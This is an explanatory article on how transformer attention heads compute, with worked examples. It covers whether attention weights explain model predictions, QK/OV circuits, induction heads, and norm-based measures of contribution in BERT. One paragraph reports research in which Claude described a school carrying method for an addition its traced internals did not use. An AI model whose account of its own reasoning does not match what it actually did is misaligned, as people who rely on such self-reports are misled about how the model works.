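# Attention heads as context mixing, and whether attention explains what a transformer does

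## What an attention head computes

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each unit of text, and an attention head moves information between positions in the sequence. At each position, the head computes weights that sum to 1 and determine how much that position and each earlier one contribute to the result. Anyone with access to the model can display these weights as a coloured map over the text, and many people have treated such maps as a record of the words the model relied on. Researchers have argued over that interpretation since 2019. Judging it requires knowing what the weights multiply and what happens to the product afterwards.

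In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. They mentioned interpretability only as a possible side benefit. They inspected the attention weights of their trained models and reported that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the network runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A token's position is its place in the sequence. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note that the name "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. An attention map therefore shows attention between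 tokens, which are not always whole words.

Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, with 512 entries in the 2017 base Transformer. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at each position, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and a later layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

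The layers alternate. After each attention layer comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which applies the same function to every position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, a process usually called context mixing. An MLP can transform only the information already at its own position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It must predict the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can learn is a table of which tokens tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). If MLPs were added without attention, the model would still have only the current token to predict from.

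After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The 2017 translation model had two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, with six layers each. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has only a decoder, with 96 layers.

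### The formulas

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices, and the first three of them project the stream down to shorter vectors, with 64 entries each in the 2017 model:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It matches the query at position $i$ against keys, and a position whose key matches passes on its value to position $i$. The head computes all three from the same vector but with different matrices, so a position's key and value can have very little in common.

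The head next compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$. The result is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \quad \text{if } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{if } j > i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The second case is the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and without the mask it could simply copy the answer from the next position. (The encoder of the original transformer has no mask, because it reads a source sentence that is already complete.)

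Vaswani and colleagues explain the square root with a short calculation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, the typical size of a score is about 8. When scores lie that far apart, the next step, the softmax, gives almost all the weight to one position. They suspected that its gradients then become so small that training stalls. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1.

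The softmax turns scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one query sum to 1. A masked position gets a weight of exactly 0, since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$. A head's attention pattern on a text is the set of all its weights on that text. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a sizeable weight.

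Two steps remain. The head forms the weighted sum of the values, and its fourth matrix projects that sum back up to the size of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, (W_O v_j)$$

The right-hand form follows because matrix multiplication is linear. Each term is one position's contribution, which is its weight times its transformed value $W_O v_j$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the weights, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine the transformed values.

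An attention layer contains several heads, eight in the 2017 model. Vaswani and colleagues give their reason for having more than one: a single head averages over positions, and the averaging stops it from drawing on different kinds of information at different places. In their description the layer joins the eight weighted sums end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals something simpler. Cut the large matrix into eight blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum of eight separate products. The heads of a layer therefore run side by side, none of them using another's output, and the layer adds all their outputs to the stream:

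$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

These formulas omit bias terms and the normalisation of the stream around each layer. Elhage and colleagues treat the normalisation as a change of scale that they can mostly fold into the neighbouring matrices. The model also needs information about position, since otherwise a first-layer score would be the same however far apart the two tokens were. Vaswani and colleagues add a pattern of sine and cosine waves to the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues add a similar pattern just before the model computes queries and keys, which keeps it out of the values.

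### Three tokens worked through

For example, a head whose queries and keys have four entries might process a text of three tokens, A, B and C. The current token is C, and its query is (2, 0, 0, 0). Since $d_k = 4$, the head divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Scaled score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
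| B | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| C | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Suppose that the transformed values have only two entries that differ from zero, and that these are (0.1, 0) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. The head then adds to the stream at C's position

$$0.665\,(0.1,\, 0) + 0.245\,(2,\, 0) + 0.090\,(0,\, 1) \approx (0.556,\; 0.090)$$

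where the final figures come from the unrounded weights. Most of the 0.556 comes from B, although A has the largest weight.

Without the division by 2, the softmax would receive scores of 4, 2 and 0 and return weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which have the same ranking but are much more concentrated on A. Adding a fourth token after C would change nothing at C's position, because the mask would give that token a weight of 0. Removing A, however, would raise B's weight from 0.245 to 0.731, even though B's key and the query would be unchanged. A weight measures how well a position matches the query *relative to the other unmasked positions*. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change any weight, so a weight of 0.665 does not show whether the match was good in absolute terms or only better than the others.

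### One attention layer on top of a recurrent network

Attention is older than the transformer, and the first disputes about it concerned an earlier design. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network, which processes text token by token and updates a vector, called the hidden state, at each step. The network was bidirectional, meaning that it processed the source sentence both forwards and backwards. For each word of the translation, the model computed a weighted sum of the source sentence's hidden states, with weights from a small network trained jointly with the rest of the model.

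Other researchers then placed a single layer of this kind between a recurrent network and a classifier. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran most of their experiments on that arrangement, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied with experiments on the same one. The recurrent part is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps). For a text of $T$ tokens it produces hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The remaining steps are

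$$\alpha_t = \text{softmax}_t\big(\varphi(h_t, Q)\big), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The query $Q$ can be the hidden representation of a question about the text. The scoring function $\varphi$ is either the scaled dot product or the "additive" form $w^{\top}\tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$, with learned $w$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Jain and Wallace found broadly comparable results with both. Finally, a single dense layer with parameters $\theta$ produces an output that $\sigma$ converts into a prediction, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how positive a film review is.

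Jain and Wallace print a heat map of one such review. The model scores the review 0.01, which is strongly negative, and the map highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time". They remark that it is tempting to conclude that this word is largely responsible for the score.

Treating attention weights as an explanation is understandably tempting in the recurrent classifier, because everything it receives from the text passes through one weighted sum, and only one layer separates that sum from the prediction. A transformer has no such bottleneck. Each head's output is one term in a long sum that also includes the position's earlier vector and the outputs of the other heads and the MLPs, and the layers above process the total again. A transformer also computes far more attention weights. For a review of 179 tokens, the average length in the film-review collection that both teams used, the recurrent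 classifier computes 179. A causal transformer with six layers of eight heads, which is tiny by present standards, would compute more than 770,000 for the same text.

In both designs, the weights apply to vectors that can hold information about more than the word at their position. The hidden state at "waste" already includes information from the words on either side, because the recurrent network has processed them. In a transformer, this mixing affects the weights from the second attention layer onward. Earlier heads have by then added information from other positions to the residual stream, so a weight on position $j$ is a weight on all the information collected there. A weight on a position amounts to a weight on a word only in a model without such mixing, like the one Jain and Wallace also tested for comparison, in which each hidden state comes from the embedding of a single token.

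Results about the recurrent classifier therefore do not automatically carry over to transformers. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the literature that grew out of the 2019 exchange and found that few works had studied attention as an explanation where many heads operate together.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In this debate, explaining a model's output means telling a person why the model produced it. Bibal and colleagues separate local explanations, which concern a single decision, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. The heat map over the film review is a local explanation, while a finding that some head links verbs to their objects across many sentences would be a global one. Most of the dispute is about local explanations.

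Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that writers on the subject often conflate. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude, Anthropic's language model, which correctly adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers traced two parallel pathways, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, which combine to give 95. When they asked Claude how it had found the answer, it plausibly described the method taught in school, carrying the 1, but mentioned neither pathway. By Anthropic's own account, the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation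 even on short prompts, so a carrying step in the untraced part can't be ruled out entirely.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Even a measured benefit to users is little evidence of such a match. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because a sensible-looking map would signal a correct answer, even though the map would show nothing about how the model decides. Checking a heat map against words that annotators have marked as important has a related fault, because it scores the map on how well it agrees with how a *person* would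 have decided.

They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

Attention weights are unusual as explanations because they are part of the computation itself. The head actually multiplied by a weight of 0.665, whereas Claude's account of its addition was separate text that it produced afterwards. An attention pattern therefore describes the averaging step exactly. Someone who offers a heat map as the reason for a prediction also claims that the output depended most on the positions with the largest weights. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that this claim needs testing even when the model has a reputation for being interpretable by design.

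Jain and Wallace ask whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that the answer depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Some writers want only a plausible rationale. By that standard, a second, different rationale for the same prediction does not discredit the first, and human judges would have to assess both. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that Jain and Wallace's objection has force for anyone who wants a faithful account. If a model can reach the same prediction with very different sets of weights, one cannot tell from the weights alone how it gets from input to output.

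## Where a head looks and what it writes

The four matrices of an attention head always act in pairs. Elhage and colleagues show this by substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas for the score and the output:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K \qquad\qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The combined matrix $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit, which computes an attention score from the vectors at two positions. The OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, transforms the vector at one position. Where a head attends and what it writes therefore depend on separate parameters, although both circuits take the same residual stream as input.

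These combined matrices are useful for analysis, but no practical software multiplies by them. In the 2017 base model each would have 512 rows and 512 columns, and Elhage and colleagues call such an implementation "horribly inefficient". Each matrix has a rank of at most 64, so a head can compare, and can pass on, at most 64 independent quantities out of the 512 in the stream.

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a transformer that has no MLPs, save its attention weights, and then run it again with those weights fixed. Apart from normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so the model's only other non-linearity is in how it computes the attention weights.

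The separation also has a drawback, which is visible in models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. In these models, one can write out both circuits as tables over pairs of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues searched them for the largest. One head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its OV circuit receives only the vector at "keep", so it raises both "mind" and "bay" in either case. The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues report that such errors are common in the heads they examined.

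### Mixing positions and recombining features

A feature, in this literature, is a direction in a model's vector space that researchers take to stand for some property of the text, such as "this noun is plural". Stack the vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix $X$, one row per position. A head's whole output is then

$$H = A\,X\,W_{OV}^{\top}$$

The weights $A$ multiply from the left and combine rows, which are positions. The OV matrix multiplies from the right and combines columns, which are the entries within each vector. Only multiplication by $A$ is context mixing. The OV matrix transforms each vector the same way in a long text as in a text of one token, where the only possible weight is 1.

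Suppose the first entry of the stream stands for "plural" and the second for "past tense", and a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a position with (1, 0) and 0.3 to a position with (0, 1). Mixing alone gives (0.7, 0.3). The head has only one weight per position, so adjusting the weights cannot copy a word's grammatical number without also copying its tense. The OV matrix can separate the two. For example, it could discard the second entry and turn the first into a different feature, "a plural verb is likely next". The attention map would look the same whether the OV matrix kept the tense or discarded it. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. The map for such a head highlights whole words, although the head copies only some of their grammatical properties.

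### The coordinates of queries and keys

Since only the products matter, the model could have used very different queries and keys. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and every key by the transpose of its inverse, and the two changes cancel:

$$(\Lambda q)^{\top}(\Lambda^{-\top} k) = q^{\top}\Lambda^{\top}\Lambda^{-\top}k = q^{\top}k$$

The earlier three-token example shows how much can change. In it, we can add the second entry of every key to its first entry and subtract the first entry of every query from its second.

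| Vector | Before | After | Dot product with the query, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query of C | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0, 0) | |
| Key of A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Key of B | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Key of C | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |

The change leaves every score, weight and output the same. But the angle between the keys of A and C goes from 90 degrees to 45, and the query of C no longer equals the key of A. A researcher trying to interpret the query's second entry would find 0 in one version and −2 in the other, even though the two models behave identically.

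Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a change of parameters alters a quantity but leaves the model's function intact, that quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the model. The lengths of queries and keys are such quantities, and so are the angles between them. Yao and colleagues discuss a method that saves memory by using the angles between stored keys to choose which ones to discard. This method would discard different keys in two versions of the same model related as in the table.

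The same freedom exists between value and output, where a matrix inserted after $W_V$ cancels against its inverse before $W_O$. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that, for plain attention, these two freedoms and reordering the heads account for every way of changing an attention layer's parameters without changing its function. The proof excludes special cases, such as two heads with the same QK matrix. The sine and cosine waves that the 2017 model adds to its embeddings don't affect this result, because they only shift the layer's input.

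Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, does restrict the freedom. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. In the score, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

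The rotation $R_{j-i}$ now stands between the two matrices, so an inserted matrix cancels only if it commutes with the rotation for every distance. Tran and colleagues show that the only such matrices rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 64 entries, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096, and it rules out the change in the table above. A pair of entries is now identifiable by its speed of rotation, but a single entry within the pair still isn't. Yao and colleagues point out that lengths and angles also remain arbitrary, because we can stretch one pair and shrink another. The rotation doesn't restrict changes on the value side.

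Other design choices limit the permitted changes further. Some models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head. Any change to the shared keys must then suit all of those queries, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this leaves fewer possible changes but doesn't rule them all out. Some models also normalise queries and keys before comparing them. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), the permitted changes must then preserve lengths as well, at least while the learned parameters of the normalisation stay fixed.

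A head's matching is still meaningful, because every change described here leaves the vector $W_K^{\top} q_i$ the same for any current position $i$. This vector is a direction in the residual stream. Without rotary encoding, a position's score is the dot product of its vector with that direction, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. With rotary encoding, there is one such direction for each distance. A claim about what a head responds to should therefore be about these directions, which do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates.

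### Is it a similarity-weighted average?

A common summary of attention is that it computes a similarity-weighted average of the context. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, give the summary a precise form by relating attention to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces to work by Nadaraya and by Watson in 1964. Kernel smoothing estimates an unknown function at a new point by averaging its known values at other points. A function of two points, the kernel, measures how similar they are, and more similar points count for more. Attention has the same form, with values $v_j$ and kernel $k$:

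$$\sum_j \frac{k(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_l k(x_i, x_l)}\; v_j, \qquad k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

A head is also often described as a soft dictionary lookup. A program's dictionary compares a query with its stored keys and returns the value whose key matches. A head compares the query with every key and returns a blend of the values, which is almost exactly one value when one score far exceeds the rest. The comparison explains the terms "query", "key" and "value", but it fails when nothing matches. A dictionary lookup can report a missing key, whereas a head's weights must sum to 1 across the available positions, however poor the matches are.

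The word "weighted" in the summary is accurate, but "similarity" is much harder to defend. A measure of similarity should give the same result in both directions, and the strict definition of a kernel requires this. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention kernel does not meet that definition. In general, $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ differs from $x_j^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_i$. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) illustrates why a language model might need this asymmetry with "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river". A symmetric table of which words occur together has the same entries for both sentences, so it can't show which noun did the flooding.

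Even a symmetric QK matrix can give similar vectors low scores. If $W_{QK}$ were the identity matrix multiplied by −1, swapping two vectors would not change their score, but a vector would score lower against a copy of itself than against any other vector of the same length. The head that attends from "in" to "keep" matches the two words because one tends to complete a phrase with the other, not because they are similar.

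One might try to save the word by applying it to queries and keys instead of tokens. Expanding the squared distance between a query and a key gives

$$\exp(q \cdot k) = \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2\right)\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q-k\rVert^2\right)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k\rVert^2\right)$$

The first factor is the same for every position and cancels in the softmax. The second measures closeness. The third favours long keys, whatever their direction. For example, the query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with an identical key but 3 with the key (3, 0). *DiScoFormer* (2025) proves a version of this identity and shows that attention becomes ordinary smoothing by distance only when all the context vectors have the same length. A more basic problem is that in plain attention, the closeness of a query and a key is not a property of the model. In the table above, the distance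 between C's query and A's key changes from 0 to 2 while the model stays the same.

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) computed $W_{QK}$ for each layer of many published models and compared the sizes of its symmetric and antisymmetric parts. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides, were consistently more symmetric than decoder-only models such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. Saponati and colleagues derive this difference from training. When a model learns from both sides, each token of a pair helps to predict the other, and the two updates to the matrix are approximately mirror images. Next-token prediction uses each pair in one direction only. They also report that a few columns of the matrix are unusually large in decoder-only models. That finding depends more on the choice of coordinates,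 because rotating the whole residual stream would change the column sizes but not the degree of symmetry. In models with rotary encoding, the plain product of the query and key matrices describes matching only at a distance of zero.

Symmetry hurts performance less than the river example suggests. Tsai and colleagues trained models with equal query and key matrices, which makes content matching symmetric. On German–English translation, the score fell from 33.98 to 33.78 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. In language modelling, perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, went from 24.10 to 24.01. These models were small by present standards, and they had other information about token order. The language model handled position through a separate, asymmetric term, and the causal mask alone gives a decoder some information about order. So a transformer can do well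 with symmetric content matching, though the standard design doesn't require it.

A head computes an average in only one step, the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The values in that sum are already projections of the stream vectors, and the output matrix transforms the result again. If $W_{OV}$ were minus the identity, a head attending entirely to its own position would write $-x_i$, cancelling the $x_i$ already in the stream. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and have strongly negative OV matrices, and they suggest that these heads may delete information from the stream. The layer then adds each head's output to the existing vector, so what the next layer receives is not an average of the input vectors in the ordinary sense. Even if $W_{OV}$ were the identity for every head, a layer of eight heads would produce $x_i$ plus eight averages, with coefficients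 summing to 9 instead of 1.

### How heads combine

A head in a later layer receives a stream to which earlier heads have already added their outputs. Take a model with one head in its first layer, and write $h_i$ for what that head added at position $i$. Before scaling, a second-layer head's score is

$$(x_i + h_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_j + h_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + h_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j + h_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j$$

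The first term compares the two tokens directly. In the second, the earlier head's output enters through the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third it enters through the key (K-composition), and in the fourth through both. These terms let a head choose positions by their surroundings as well as by their tokens.

V-composition affects what a head moves. If the first head carries information from position $l$ to position $j$ and the second carries it on to position $i$, the pair acts like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would together move information from two tokens back. No attention map shows the virtual head's pattern, because each real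 head's map covers only one of the two steps.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so virtual heads could matter a lot in deep models. But when Elhage and colleagues froze all the attention patterns in a two-layer model without MLPs and removed only the virtual heads (the V-composition terms), they found a small effect on the model's loss, its average prediction error. Because the patterns stayed frozen, the experiment did not test Q- or K-composition, and K-composition turned out to be central.

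### Induction, step by step

In the same two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads, a name they introduced for heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. For example, suppose that the text is "Aunt Sally laughed. Aunt", that each word and the full stop is one token, and that the model must predict what comes next.

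A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, and its OV circuit writes information about the previous token into the residual stream at the current position. At "Sally", it attends to "Aunt" and writes that the previous token was "Aunt". This information occupies different directions from the ones that represent the current token, so the vector at "Sally" now encodes both tokens.

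The second-layer head then computes a query at the final "Aunt". Its QK circuit matches "the current token is *Aunt*" on the query side with "the token before was *Aunt*" on the key side. If a match gives a scaled score of 6 and everything else gives 0, the weights are:

| Position | Token | Mark from the first layer | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Sally | after "Aunt" | 6 | 0.990 |
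| 3 | laughed | after "Sally" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | . | after "laughed" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | Aunt | after "." | 0 | 0.002 |

The second head's OV circuit reads the identity of the token at position 2, "Sally", and writes a vector at position 5 that raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token. It does not use the mark, which is also at position 2.

This QK matrix is far from symmetric. Transposing it would match "the token before was a full stop" at position 5 with "the current token is a full stop" at position 4, and the head would attend to the wrong place. The example also shows that an accurate attention map can mislead. The second head's map highlights "Sally" and gives the first "Aunt" a weight of 0.002. But if that first "Aunt" is replaced with "Cousin", the mark at "Sally" changes, the match disappears and the head no longer promotes "Sally". The prediction depends on a token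 to which this head gives almost no weight, through a first-layer head whose own map shows only that each position attends to the one before it.

A single attention layer could not do this. Its copying heads can attend from "Aunt" to "Sally" only if training has already made that continuation likely. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words tend to follow each other doesn't help. The heads attended to the positions the account predicts. Attention weights must sum to one, so when the current token has not occurred earlier, a trained induction head attends to the special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

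The random sequences are stronger evidence of the behaviour than of the mechanism. To check the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the relevant matrix products. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Positive eigenvalues suggest that a matrix maps tokens to themselves, as both matching and copying require. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. The researchers had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because a large matrix product need not have positive eigenvalues. They also concede that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

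They later found a bug in the software that had measured composition. The corrected figures still show K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The single mark in the example is thus the minimal version of the mechanism, and the trained model used a richer one. If the residual stream contains positional information, a model can also perform induction with a different algorithm that operates on the positions themselves. Observing that a head behaves like an induction head therefore does not show which algorithm produced the behaviour.

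### The framework restated in features

In 2021 researchers had no method for extracting features from a model's vectors, so Elhage and colleagues relied on eigenvalues. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the framework in the July 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and described the same heads using three kinds of feature. For a property X of a token, there may be a feature X, a feature prev(X) for "the previous token had X", and a feature say(X) that makes the model produce a token with X.

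In these terms, the OV circuit of a copying head maps X to say(X), and that of a previous-token head maps X to prev(X). An induction head has the OV circuit of a copying head, and its QK circuit matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key. Olah adds a second match, between prev(Y) in the query and a feature for "Y was two tokens back" in the key, which extends the comparison to longer stretches of text, much as the corrected composition figures suggest. The restatement also explains why the eigenvalues had worked in small models. Token embeddings are roughly a set of X features, and the final output matrix is roughly a set of say(X) features, so a copying circuit written in those terms is close to diagonal, with positive entries.

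X could also be "a family title" or "a word in French" rather than the identity of a token, and the same circuits would then describe a head that continues a pattern without repeating any word. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) similarly extends the tables for one-layer models, rewriting a head's computation as a weighted sum of rules about one feature followed later by another. Olah's post contains no new experiment, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary ideas that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. At the end of the same month, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues published *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), which gives a method for explaining a model's attention patterns through the features that interact in them.

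## Why a large attention weight can mean a small contribution

Measuring each contribution in the three-token example by its length changes the ranking of the tokens:

| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Length | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) | 0.067 | 10% |
| B | 0.245 | (2, 0) | (0.489, 0) | 0.489 | 76% |
| C | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) | 0.090 | 14% |

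A comes first by weight and last by contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking positions by the length, or norm, of the contribution:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

The second factor is the length of the transformed value, $W_O v_j$. Changing coordinates between value and output can change the length of $v_j$ but not that of $W_O v_j$, so the measure avoids the arbitrariness described earlier.

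Length doesn't measure direction, though. If C's transformed value were (−5.44, 0), its contribution would cancel B's almost exactly, even though both contributions would be long.

### Separators and common words in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a special token that marks the start and a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that separators receive very large weights, and that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suspected that a head attends to a separator when it has no useful information to collect.

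The norms support that suspicion. Separators, start markers and punctuation had large weights but generally small contributions. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed value was −0.69 (on a scale from −1 to 1). It was −0.34 for start markers, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. So a short transformed value tends to offset a large weight only for a few kinds of token. For ordinary words, weight and length are nearly unrelated, and the typical spread of lengths within a head was 22% of the average, so ranking words by weight will often give roughly the right order of contribution. Lengths vary much more in some heads, and in one second-layer head they ran from 0.96 to 12.66.

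BERT also reduces the contribution of common words, but an attention map doesn't show most of this reduction because it comes from the transformed values. These were shorter for more common words (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while the attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

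A second experiment used a German–English translation model to match each translated word with its source word. Choosing the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% against human alignments in the best layer, and choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. Two older programs built for this task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this agreement with human judgement shows only that the norms are plausible.

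### The vector that was already there

The step that carries a position's existing vector past the heads is the residual connection, and that vector can be much larger than anything the heads write. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, therefore split the result at position $i$ into a part from other positions and a part from position $i$ itself:

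$$c_i = g\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{j \ne i} A_{ij} W_O v_j\Big), \qquad p_i = g\Big(x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} A_{ii} W_O v_i\Big)$$

The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

The function $g$ is layer normalisation, which BERT applies after the addition. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. It also adds a learned constant, which belongs to neither part. The other three operations can be applied to each part separately, using the standard deviation of the whole sum, so the split is exact.

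Suppose that C's own vector in the example was (0, 2) and that there is no normalisation. A and B together contribute (0.556, 0). C keeps (0, 2) and adds (0, 0.090) by attending to itself. The ratio is then 0.556 / (0.556 + 2.090), or 21%, although 91% of the attention weight went to other positions. The same gap appears in trained models. The table gives the average share of mixing according to five measures, for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type:

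| What the measure counts | Example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 91.0% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of contributions | 86.1% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual connection fixed at one half | 45.5% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual vector | 21.0% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | – | 18.8% | 16.2% |

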